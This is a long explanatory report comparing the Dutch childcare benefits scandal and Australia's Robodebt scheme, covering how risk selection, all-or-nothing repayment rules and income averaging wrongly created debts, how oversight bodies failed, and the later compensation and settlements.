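Few people objected or appealed. The nearly 93,000 claims that the risk model selected led to 3,700 objections and 334 appeals, according to the agency's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. Even if every objection was to a decision to cut or stop a benefit, only about 6% of those decisions led to one. A manager could easily have concluded that the other 94% gave no grounds for complaint.

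The case files in the same study suggest otherwise. Of the 600 childcare claims that the researchers sampled from the model's selections, 67 led to an objection or a request for review, and 46 of those succeeded. The details are more revealing than the total:

| Sampled childcare claims selected by the model | Number of claims | Objected or asked for review | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 100 | 30 | 21 |
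| Benefit cut by at least 45% | 100 | 16 | 11 |
| Benefit cut by less than 45% | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Benefit unchanged or raised | 200 | 6 | 4 |
| Claimant later recognized as a victim | 100 | 11 | 9 |

Of the 100 people whose benefit the agency had stopped, 21 got the decision changed and 70 never challenged it. If those 70 had objected and succeeded half as often as the people who did object, the agency would have had to correct about 24 more decisions. This is only a guess, since people with good evidence are probably more likely to object. In principle, the number of decisions that needed correcting could be anywhere from 21 to 91.

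A successful objection means that the agency had withheld money from a family that was entitled to at least some of it. The official had not always made a mistake, since the parent may have sent in a missing document late.

The last row is the most worrying because 89 of its 100 people, all later recognized as victims of the scandal, had not objected to the decision in the sample. An agency therefore could not have found its victims by counting objections. The 89 decisions were not necessarily all wrong, since for some people the injustice may have happened in another year.

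Many of these parents had already stopped corresponding with the agency. For the 600 childcare claims, the agency sent 448 letters asking for information and received no reply or an incomplete one to 221 of them. It sent a reminder in only 71 of those cases. In the comparison group of "high benefit, high risk" checks, it sent 14 reminders for 197 such cases. A parent who had missed or misunderstood the first letter might also miss or misunderstand the decision that followed.

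Parents who wanted to object had reason to be discouraged. The 2020 committee found that the agency explained its decisions poorly, handled objections slowly and did not keep that work independent of the officials who had made the original decisions. A parent who asked a lawyer after 2012 would probably also have heard that the highest court sided with the agency.

Perfect letters and prompt replies would not have solved this last problem. An objection tests whether the agency applied its rule correctly. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a mother who could not prove she had paid the last €300 of her contribution would have lost, so she might sensibly have decided not to object. If she had objected anyway, the agency would have recorded its decision as correct.

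### The Palmen memo and the Ombudsman's report

In one investigation, known as CAF 11, the tax authority's fraud team consulted prosecutors and the fiscal investigation service and concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare organization. The benefits agency, which had stopped payments to the organization's clients as a group, still put them through its strict checks.

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the agency, sent its management team a memo about the mistakes the agency had made in CAF 11 and advised compensating the parents. The managers decided instead to keep investigating the parents one by one before making any offers, and nobody told Wiebes about the memo.

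Palmen described the problem in a memo and proposed a remedy while it was still limited to a few hundred known families. But the memo went to the managers of the organization she was criticizing, and there was no obvious next step once they had said no. The committee observed that the agency's legal adviser was supposed to supervise the correct application of the law, yet could not give advice independently of the rest of the tax authority.

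The Tweede Kamer did not see the whole memo until the autumn of 2020. The government had held back its most important parts under a policy of keeping officials' personal opinions confidential.

In August 2017, the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies but cannot force them to act, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), a report on CAF 11 that dealt with 232 families. He concluded that the agency had treated them unfairly and taken far too long over their objections, and noted that the Council of State had already condemned the way the agency stopped their benefits. He recommended an apology and compensation.

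Less than a month later, MPs asked Wiebes in writing whether the parents had suffered unnecessarily. He replied that there was no evidence of this. When the committee questioned him in 2020, he called that answer "idiotic".

Wiebes left office that October. Officials told his successor, Menno Snel, that CAF 11 had been badly handled but that there had been good reasons for the investigation, and that the agency had changed its working method in 2016. Snel regarded the case as isolated and thought it was being resolved. Only parents whom the agency found to be entitled after a further check received an apology, and they had to apply for damages themselves.

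The Ombudsman had used the cases of 232 families to show how the agency worked, but the ministry treated them as a list of cases to settle, which made his warning easy to contain. He had also pointed out that the law required the agency to give parents a second chance to send in documents. The agency at first gave this second chance only in a few types of check, and introduced it more widely only in 2020, after press coverage and more questions from the Ombudsman.

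### Questions from MPs and journalists

Press reports on Bulgarian fraud had helped to create the hard line in 2013, and the press later helped to end it. By then MPs were also asking questions, but they often learned little from the answers. In May 2018 they asked about the label "intent or gross negligence", and the ministry answered in general terms. That July, the junior minister for social affairs, Tamara van Ark, promised to explore smaller repayments, but the work never got properly under way.

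Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept asking about CAF 11, which prompted the tax authority to re-examine why it had started the investigation. On 4 June 2019, Snel learned that the reasons were too weak and that the authority had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. He now wanted to compensate them.

Even then Snel did not act quickly. The cabinet left the form of the compensation to the committee under Piet Hein Donner, partly because it feared setting an expensive precedent and partly because it hoped a respected outsider would settle the argument. Snel also agreed that the agency should continue compulsory debt collection in similar cases. He suspended it in November, when the Tweede Kamer insisted.

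He received fuller information about the label at around the same time, again after press reports and pressure from MPs. The government later estimated that the agency had applied it to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A random check found that the label was unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020, because the agency had no clear evidence, had not recorded its reasons properly or had not told the parents what they were. Unlike an unfair repayment demand, a wrong label was hard for parents to contest, since some had never been told why they had it.

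### The Council of State changes course

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule. It ruled that the agency could set the benefit in proportion to the childcare costs parents had actually paid, and that it had to weigh the consequences for parents before reclaiming money. Snel and Van Ark had already decided to work on proportionate payments two weeks before the ruling, and the cabinet introduced them by decree on 25 December.

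The judges had some grounds for their earlier position. Parliament had passed a strict law, and had considered a hardship clause but left it out. A court that added the exception anyway could fairly be accused of writing the law itself. In a November 2021 review of their childcare benefit rulings, the judges explained that they had read the law as mandatory and wanted to treat similar cases alike, but admitted that they had stuck to the strict line for too long.

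That admission seems right. The 2020 committee found no sign in the bill or the debates on it that parliament had wanted an all-or-nothing rule. The judges could have accepted that the law had no hardship clause and still asked whether it required the agency to ignore every euro a parent had paid. They also saw appeal after appeal from parents with enormous debts, which should have made them doubt the all-or-nothing reading.

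### How each institution relied on the others

Several former finance ministers and junior ministers told the 2020 committee that the tax authority kept important information from them. Weekers and Wiebes described a "layer of loam" through which bad news did not rise. The committee found some support for this. Snel never received a memo showing that people labelled with intent or gross negligence still owed €192 million from the years 2005 to 2012. Several senior officials said they had felt uneasy about the all-or-nothing rule, but very little of this appears in what they sent to ministers.

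Weekers and Wiebes both knew about the rule and had questioned it, and Asscher had letters from the victims, but they had no sense of how many families were affected. The regular reports they received covered totals, targets and performance indicators. Wiebes, for example, received statistics on the fraud team's results in 2015 and 2016, but nothing about its methods or what happened to the parents. Officials also tended to present the cases as fraud, so a large debt looked to ministers like a sign that the policy was working.

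The committee described a culture of separate responsibilities in which nobody took charge of the whole problem:

- The tax authority thought that only a change in the law could end the rule, but never put a concrete amendment to ministers.
- The finance ministry needed the agreement of social affairs to change the law, while social affairs regarded the debts as a matter for finance.
- The judges applied what they took to be parliament's intention.
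- Parliament relied on ministers for its information, and often received answers that were late, incomplete or wrong.

Each of these positions can be defended on its own. Together they meant that every institution could regard the rule as somebody else's decision.

The Tweede Kamer inquiry of 2024, unlike the 2020 committee, was asked to examine the Tweede Kamer's own part in this. It concluded that most MPs had failed both as lawmakers and as overseers. They had approved bad laws, failed to fix them and, along with journalists, pushed for tougher action on fraud. The inquiry was also harsher on the administrative judges, who it said had ignored distressing cases they knew about. It warned that the same patterns still existed and that another scandal could happen "tomorrow".

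### The resignation and the compensation scheme

Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021, four weeks after the committee presented its report. Most of the CAF 11 parents had received compensation by then. Working out who else was entitled to it has taken the government far longer than the cabinet had hoped.

By the end of 2025 the scheme had assessed all of its more than 69,000 applications, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Parents recognized as victims get at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that amount, and the average was about €40,400, according to official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.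 That is nearly 480 times the €25 million that the benefits agency was supposed to recoup each year through its extra checks.

Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is the junior minister in charge of the scheme. Her main problem is the claims from parents who say they lost more than the standard compensation covers, for example because they became ill or had to sell their home. Parents had submitted more than 20,000 of these claims by June 2026, and the government expected about 26,000 in total, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter Palmen sent to parliament in July. The committee that originally handled the claims would have needed at least another ten to twenty years.

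The government has therefore offered parents two faster routes. One is MijnHerstel, its own online service, and the other is SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien that bases the compensation on a parent's account of what happened. The cover letter to the newest official progress report, which covers January to June 2026, says MijnHerstel has got up to speed. The letter is reproduced in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). But Palmen's July letter reported that only about 75 of the roughly 2,300 parents registered with MijnHerstel had signed a settlement there.

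Four out of five parents choose SGH. It completes about 300 claims a month but would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Parents wait 180 days before SGH starts on their claim, according to a *Trouw* report that the MP Moinat cites in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). By October the government was expected to miss the target, and Palmen put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

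The courts have had trouble speeding up decisions. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties the government pays for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen acknowledged that the system had been unable to help so many parents on time and had not complied with the law.

There is also a dispute about whether the scheme has recognized too many people. The newspaper *NRC* reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly been classed as victims, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings about it. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarizes the report, which drew on seven people closely involved in the assessments. Palmen called *NRC*'s report incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit the agency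 stopped because they supposedly did not answer its letters. Palmen says the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied.

She is right that such records cannot show who was a victim, but this also makes it hard to rule out that *NRC*'s estimate is roughly correct. The Ministerie van Financiën could find out more only by repeating the full assessments, which Palmen has refused to do because it would cause further delay and put the parents through renewed uncertainty.

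The state may also owe more to the victims' children. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for the harm suffered by the children of one affected parent. A week later three MPs asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

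## Robodebt: debts calculated from average income, 2015–2019

Under a scheme the public came to call Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money from many people whose benefit claims had nothing wrong with them. The department ran Centrelink, the service that pays most Australian benefits. From 2015, the department estimated what people had earned each fortnight by spreading their annual wages evenly over the year. If the estimate implied a smaller benefit than they had received, they had to repay the difference.

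### Fortnightly benefits and annual tax records

Australian law bases unemployment benefit on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who loses a job gets help straight away, even after a year of high earnings. Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments* shows that in late 2016, parents with a partner could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing any benefit. They lost 50 cents for each dollar between A$104 and A$254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017) lists the same thresholds a year later for Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, with a full rate of A$538.80 a fortnight for a single adult.

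The tax office, by contrast, normally had only one income total per job per year, with the employment dates the employer gave. This total can suggest that someone earned more than they declared to Centrelink, but it cannot show when they earned it.

The department had been comparing the two sets of records since 2004. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how staff used to handle mismatches. The comparison produced about 300,000 a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 that looked riskiest. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips. If these did not settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, and then worked out any overpayment from actual fortnightly earnings.

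Before the department made averaging routine, officers could average a person's annual income only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual income for each period. The department's guidelines warned them that the result would be wrong for anyone who had worked for part of the year and was entitled to the full benefit for the rest, so the department already knew about this flaw.

### What changed in 2015

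Under the new scheme, a check went like this:

1. The department compared the employer's total with the earnings the person had declared.
2. If the mismatch was large enough, it sent a letter giving the person 21 days to confirm or correct the employer's figure online.
3. If the person entered plausible earnings for every fortnight, the computer used those.
4. If the person did not reply, left gaps or simply confirmed the total, the computer spread the unexplained income evenly over the employment dates that the employer had reported, which often covered the whole financial year.
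5. The computer applied the income test to these average fortnights and issued a debt for the difference, often with a 10% penalty on top.

Staff handled the first 100,000 cases by hand from July 2015, already using average income. The online system started with about 1,000 cases in July 2016, and from September the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, about 39 times as many as it used to do in a year.

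### A worked example

A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims Newstart from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings in those months, so she owes nothing.

Her employer, however, has given the tax office the whole financial year, July to June, as her period of employment. If she does not answer the letter, the calculation at the late 2016 rates is:

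- Averaged income: 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- Benefit lost per fortnight: 0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = A$522.60
- Debt for the 13 fortnights on Newstart: 13 × 522.60 = A$6,793.80

The penalty brings this to A$7,473.18. That is more than she received while she was out of work, since 13 fortnights of full Newstart come to only A$7,004.40, even at the 2017 rate. (Real reviews covered earlier years, when the thresholds were somewhat different.)

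Averaging can also give the right answer, for example when a man earns A$1,000 every fortnight all year, claims Newstart from January to June and declares no earnings.

| | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight while on Newstart | 0 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings declared to Centrelink | 0 | 0 |
| Total in the tax records | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
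| True overpayment | 0 | A$6,793.80 |
| Debt from averaging | A$6,793.80 | A$6,793.80 |

The man owes the full debt. But the records that the department compared are identical for both people, and by averaging income, the department treated everyone as if they were in his position.

Averaging can work even when wages vary. If someone is on benefit all year and always earns enough to lose 60 cents of each extra dollar, but never enough to lose the benefit altogether, it makes no difference which fortnight a dollar falls in. In other cases, averaging can make the debt too small or too large. If someone on Newstart earns nothing one fortnight and conceals earnings of A$400 the next, the true overpayment is A$162.60, but averaging gives only A$96 because it applies the free A$104 twice. If the concealed earnings are A$2,000 instead, the true overpayment is one fortnight's benefit, A$538.80 at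 the 2017 rate, but averaging gives A$1,045.20.

Glenn asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts would come out too high and how many too low. It had not.

One of his cases, a woman he calls Ms H, closely resembles the first example. She left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed Newstart, but the tax records showed her in that job for the whole financial year. The department told her she owed A$5,874.53 and later reduced the debt to zero.

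### How rare steady earnings were

Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, tested the scheme's assumption of steady income as part of his work for the royal commission into robodebt. He used government data on people who received the main working-age and student benefits from 2010–11 to 2018–19, and summarized the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among recipients with any income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had stable income over a financial year, compared with around 5% on Newstart and 5 to 10% on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable income had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

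These figures do not measure how many debts were wrong, because averaging uneven earnings sometimes still gives the correct debt. Movement on and off benefits is a bigger problem for the method, because it produces cases like the woman's in the example. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point that year. Students were especially at risk of wrong debts because the academic year starts in the middle of the tax year. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit for the other six, but the department averaged her wages over the whole year.

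Whiteford also pointed out that averaging, which assumed steady earnings, contradicted decades of policy encouraging people on benefits to take irregular work. Since 1980, parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage part-time and casual work. For example, the Australian Government's *More generous income tests* (2005) announced that Newstart recipients would lose at most 60 cents of each extra dollar they earned, instead of 70.

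### The claimant had to prove the debt wrong

Before Robodebt, an officer wrote to the employer if a recipient did not answer, but under Robodebt the department treated the lack of an answer as grounds for a debt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the department as inviting recipients to "rebut the inference" that they had under-reported their income.

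It is reasonable to ask people about a mismatch, as Glenn accepted, because they usually know better than the tax office when they worked. But the department was asking for fortnightly earnings from as far back as five years or more. Its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, according to the royal commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Some employers had closed or would not help. The department could still have demanded payroll records itself, but it had stopped doing so to save staff time.

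The letters made it harder to respond properly. Until January 2017, the department deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number to push people online. It also asked people to "confirm" their income without clearly warning them that it might average the figure. A casual security guard, Mr S in the Ombudsman's report, confirmed his annual total because it was correct. He said he had claimed Newstart only when he was not working. The department billed him A$3,777.43, then reduced the debt to zero after he gave it more details of his earnings.

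Officials had good reason to expect averaging to be the normal outcome. In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figure. The department would therefore probably average the income of about 80% of people. By 27 January 2017, it had issued averaged debts to 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system, according to the royal commission's overview.

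The computer also added the 10% penalty when someone did not respond, even though the letter might have gone to an address they had left years before. By law, the penalty applied only if the debt arose because someone had withheld details of their income, or had knowingly or recklessly supplied wrong ones, and had no reasonable excuse. The Australian department was inferring fault from an unanswered letter, much as the Dutch agency had inferred bad faith from the size of a debt.

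### How a mismatch became a saving

Robodebt was the largest part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The package also assigned federal police officers to work on welfare fraud, and Scott Morrison, the social services minister, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, later wrote that the evidence before her showed fraud in the welfare system to be "miniscule".

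Two proxy objectives replaced the goal of paying people correctly. The department treated a mismatch between two records as an overpayment, and the government treated the money demanded as a sign that the scheme was working.

The department first substituted a proxy for actual debts in its savings forecast. It had found 866,857 mismatches for the three years from 2010–11 to 2012–13 and expected to save A$1.1 billion by reviewing them, or about A$1,270 each. It seems to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant hundreds of thousands of debts. But a mismatch might have an innocent explanation, such as one employer appearing under two names. Staff had also already investigated the 20,000 or so riskiest files from each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the basis for such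 savings assumptions so that the finance department can test them.

Once the scheme was running, the people in charge measured its success by reviews completed and savings achieved, according to a passage in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. By both measures, a wrong debt counted as much as a correct one. Checking with an employer would have hurt both measures, because it took staff time and might have eliminated the debt.

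About 20% of people who received a letter turned out to have no debt, much the same as under the old checks. This made the scheme look no less accurate than before, which reassured Glenn. But the share without a debt should have risen, because the old checks had covered only the riskiest files, while the new ones included hundreds of thousands that the department had ranked lower. It probably stayed level because the department was now averaging the income of people who did not answer, which gave many of them a debt whether or not they owed anything.

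### How many people, and how much money

The published totals differ mainly because they count different groups:

- About 381,000 people received refunds totalling A$746 million, according to the royal commission's overview. These are people who had paid at least part of a debt that relied on averaging.
- More than 400,000 people faced unlawful debts totalling A$1.73 billion, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. This total presumably also includes people who had not paid anything yet.
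- The scheme demanded money from 526,000 people, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt*. The article describes all of this money as not owed. The number probably covers everyone with a debt under the scheme, including some whose debts rested on payslips and were correct.

The commission's overview also reports that the government wrote off A$1.751 billion of debt. This is so close to the total amount raised that it probably includes debts people had already paid, in which case adding it to the A$746 million in refunds would count those payments twice, and about A$1 billion was still unpaid when the government gave up its claim in 2020.

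Robodebt had a net cost of A$565.2 million, according to Eureka Street. Government agencies spent A$971 million on it, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. If the net cost is that spending minus the savings, the scheme saved about A$406 million, less than a quarter of what the government had expected from the whole package.

### What it did to people

The department could collect a debt without the person's agreement. It withheld part of current recipients' benefits if they had not arranged to repay within 28 days. It took money from former recipients' tax refunds and bank accounts, mostly through automatic notices, and could stop people from leaving the country. Some people first learned of their debt when a collection agency contacted them.

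A student whom Glenn calls Ms C had worked casually for several employers while on benefits. The department demanded A$4,386.09, and she agreed to pay A$500 at once and A$80 a week. She wrote to the minister that she had missed shifts because she spent hours on the phone to Centrelink, that she had lost her job through stress and that she was having suicidal thoughts. When an officer recalculated the debt by hand, it came to A$507.55.

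Glenn's report gives the amounts before and after reassessment for six people, including her. Together their debts fell 92%, from A$20,597 to A$1,717. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain to an ombudsman, so the average error across the scheme was probably smaller. But people who never complained usually had nobody to recalculate their debts. The royal commission concluded that some had undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they were practically or psychologically unable to disprove the debt.

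The commission was also aware that a number of people had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. In the passages that Self Employed Australia reproduces, it notes that these deaths may have led to internal reviews of individual cases but did not prompt either of the two departments responsible to review the whole scheme.

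## Why legal advice, tribunals and the Ombudsman did not stop Robodebt

Government lawyers doubted the legality of income averaging before Robodebt began, and tribunal members later rejected averaged debts hundreds of times. The scheme still ran for more than four years. The government abandoned the scheme only in November 2019, when it would otherwise have had to defend averaging in the Federal Court.

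### How the 2014 advice dropped out of the Cabinet proposal

The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of benefit policy. Human Services described the idea in an internal minute in June 2014 and told Social Services about it that October, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

Social Services asked its own lawyers, who replied before the end of the year that the law depended on what a person actually earned or received each fortnight, so averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff wrote more bluntly that averaging did not comply with the legislation and that the resulting debts might be wrong.

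The royal commission found no evidence that Social Services passed on the legal advice at the time. The broadcaster SBS reported from the commission's hearings that Human Services sought legal help three times in 2015 but never asked directly whether averaging was lawful.

But Human Services knew what Social Services had concluded. On 12 February 2015 it sent ministers a briefing that mentioned Social Services' view that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

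By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the royal commission's explanation that the drafters avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and by falsely stating that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income. The Cabinet committee on spending approved the scheme on 25 March as one of 51 proposals in that year's social services budget.

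The National Anti-Corruption Commission traced the change to Mark Withnell, the general manager of business integrity at Human Services. On 27 February he told two Social Services officials, Kimber and McBride, that the revised scheme would not use averaging. To support this claim, he deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal and added the sentence about income assessment.

However, both officials had realised by 25 March that the scheme did involve averaging. They had also accepted Human Services' argument that automatic averaging was no different in principle, because its officers had always averaged income "as a last resort". This argument was weak because the new scheme left out the search for evidence that used to come first, and averaging became the usual outcome of an online review rather than a last resort.

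Social Services could have asked the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, for a second opinion in 2014. An official named Brown told the royal commission that he had thought this unnecessary because the internal advice was decisive enough to end the proposal. The advice probably was that decisive, but it had no force once his colleagues changed their minds. The anti-corruption commission considers it very likely that competent independent advice would have stopped the scheme from going ahead without new legislation.

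### Tribunal decisions that the public never saw

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the judge Kyrou (2024) cites the royal commission's count of first-tier decisions on averaging between 2016 and 2022. Members made 431 decisions that questioned averaging as proof of a debt, roughly four out of five of those counted, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. Some members held that averaged debts were unlawful, while others found only that the department had not shown the amount to be correct.

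Tribunal decisions that overturned a debt had little effect on other people's debts. First-tier hearings were private, with only the claimant present, and the tribunal did not publish the outcomes. It usually published second-tier decisions, but a case reached that tier only if one side appealed the first result. A claimant whose debt had been overturned had no reason to appeal, so Human Services could keep its defeats out of public view by not appealing either.

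The department never appealed against any of the tribunal's decisions. Its lawyers usually concluded that the tribunal had made no error of law, but a May 2018 recommendation against appealing also warned that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission found that the lack of appeals had also shielded Social Services from bad publicity.

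Some tribunal members had accepted averaging, and Human Services used this to justify carrying on, although it does not fit well with the lawyers' conclusion. The department should have followed the adverse decisions in similar cases if they were legally sound, and it could have appealed against one to settle the question if it thought they were wrong.

In March 2017, Professor Carney, a tribunal member, required Human Services to make submissions on specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions skipped two of his questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law. Human Services found no grounds to challenge the ruling, but did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases. According to Kyrou, it should have done so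 under its duty as a "model litigant", the standard of fair conduct Australia expects of government bodies in legal disputes.

The rulings did not reach the right people inside the department either. The royal commission found that nobody had told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about the adverse decisions. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews of disputed decisions, admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that robodebts were not legally enforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

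As in the Netherlands, very few of the people affected reached a tribunal. Beach puts the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000, so there was roughly one adverse tribunal decision for every thousand people.

### What officials told the Ombudsman

In January 2017, after heavy public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on the office's own initiative. Human Services paused the online system while it made improvements. What followed is mostly a matter of a few letters:

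- On 16 January two senior Social Services officials, Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert, met the Ombudsman's staff. According to the royal commission, neither mentioned the 2014 advice.
- On 19 February the Ombudsman asked for any legal advice on averaging. The reply, dated 23 February, left out the 2014 advice.
- On 24 February the Ombudsman's office asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent a document that combined the 2014 advice with a new one from 2017, along with an explanation of why the first no longer applied.

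Social Services falsely claimed that Human Services had changed its plans for averaging in response to the concerns in early 2015, that new legislation was therefore no longer necessary, and that the 2014 advice had been about a different proposal. The department also withheld its 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that the lawyers had assessed essentially the same scheme. The royal commission considered the 2017 advice wrong and believed that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure.

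In April the acting Ombudsman, Glenn, concluded that the system complied with the law and government policy. The scheme then resumed. Glenn had documented debts that fell to zero after proper review, but the departments could cite his legal conclusion whenever anyone questioned the scheme.

By March, the Ombudsman's office had advice that cast doubt on averaging, and it could have insisted on seeing the instructions or asked an outside lawyer. But a senior official had addressed this doubt in writing, and the tribunal had not published Carney's ruling from the same month. To take either step, the office would have needed to suspect that the department was lying.

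### An unfinished report and staff who objected

Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help fix the scheme's operational problems. The contract included a final report, which PwC had largely finished by around June, when someone told the firm not to deliver it. The department still paid the rest of the fee.

The royal commission blamed Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of Human Services, and believed she wanted to stop the Ombudsman from discovering that the scheme was unlawful. This motive is less convincing because the Ombudsman had already reported in April, although the office could have looked at the scheme again.

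The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Malisa Golightly, who was responsible for the contract, had more likely given the instruction without Campbell's involvement. Golightly had tried more than once to influence PwC's results and was very worried about being criticised for her part in the scheme. The commission also relied on Campbell's sworn denial. Its conclusion remains an inference, because neither PwC nor the department could produce a record of the instruction. Both women were concerned about leaks and freedom of information requests, which gave them a possible motive, since a report that PwC never delivered could not be leaked from the department's files.

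Both departments could also leave legal advice unfinished. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that they either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had decided not to.

Some staff objected. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the royal commission he had raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, called the departmental advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get". Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* reports that she found in-house lawyers seldom cited legislation or court rulings and took a "remarkably passive approach".

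In 2018 the new secretary of Human Services, Renée Leon, raised the question of legality with the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino. The royal commission found that Musolino dishonestly overstated the case for averaging because she feared people would find out that she had failed to give proper advice in 2017. The anti-corruption commission later cleared her of corrupt conduct.

The royal commission also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback on new programs. But speaking up may still put staff at risk. In July 2026 a Services Australia employee alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the royal commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

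### Test cases and the class action

A Federal Court case was much harder to contain than one at the tribunal's first tier, because the hearing would be public and a ruling on what the law meant would apply to everyone.

While preparing for the first test case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, Human Services received legal advice that averaging was not a lawful way to calculate a debt. An official named Storen told the royal commission that he had thought the advice applied only to Masterton. Counsel for the commission replied that it concerned provisions covering all social security recipients, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). Holmes asked why, if the department was so confident about averaging, it had not defended the method in court. Dutch officials had similarly treated their Ombudsman's report as applying only to the case it examined.

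In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's leading courtroom lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. It also conceded the second test case, brought by Deanna Amato, the student whose wages the department had averaged over a whole year.

Lawyers filed a class action on 19 November 2019. The Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million in June 2021, on top of the refunds. The judge called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and suggested that a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

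He did not have the thousands of documents that the royal commission later made public. In September 2024 two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal against the settlement. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew, or did not care, that their actions were unlawful and likely to cause harm. The government agreed to a new settlement before any court decided that claim.

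Beach approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million in legal costs. The two settlements together come to A$660.5 million. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure probably adds the settlements to the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts that the government refunded or cancelled. If so, most of it is money the government was never entitled to.

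About 125,000 people have registered. Those who paid more than they owed can take A$1,750 without proving loss, and others can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible for these payments can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People who became psychiatrically ill after the death of someone close to them can also claim if a robodebt materially contributed to the death.

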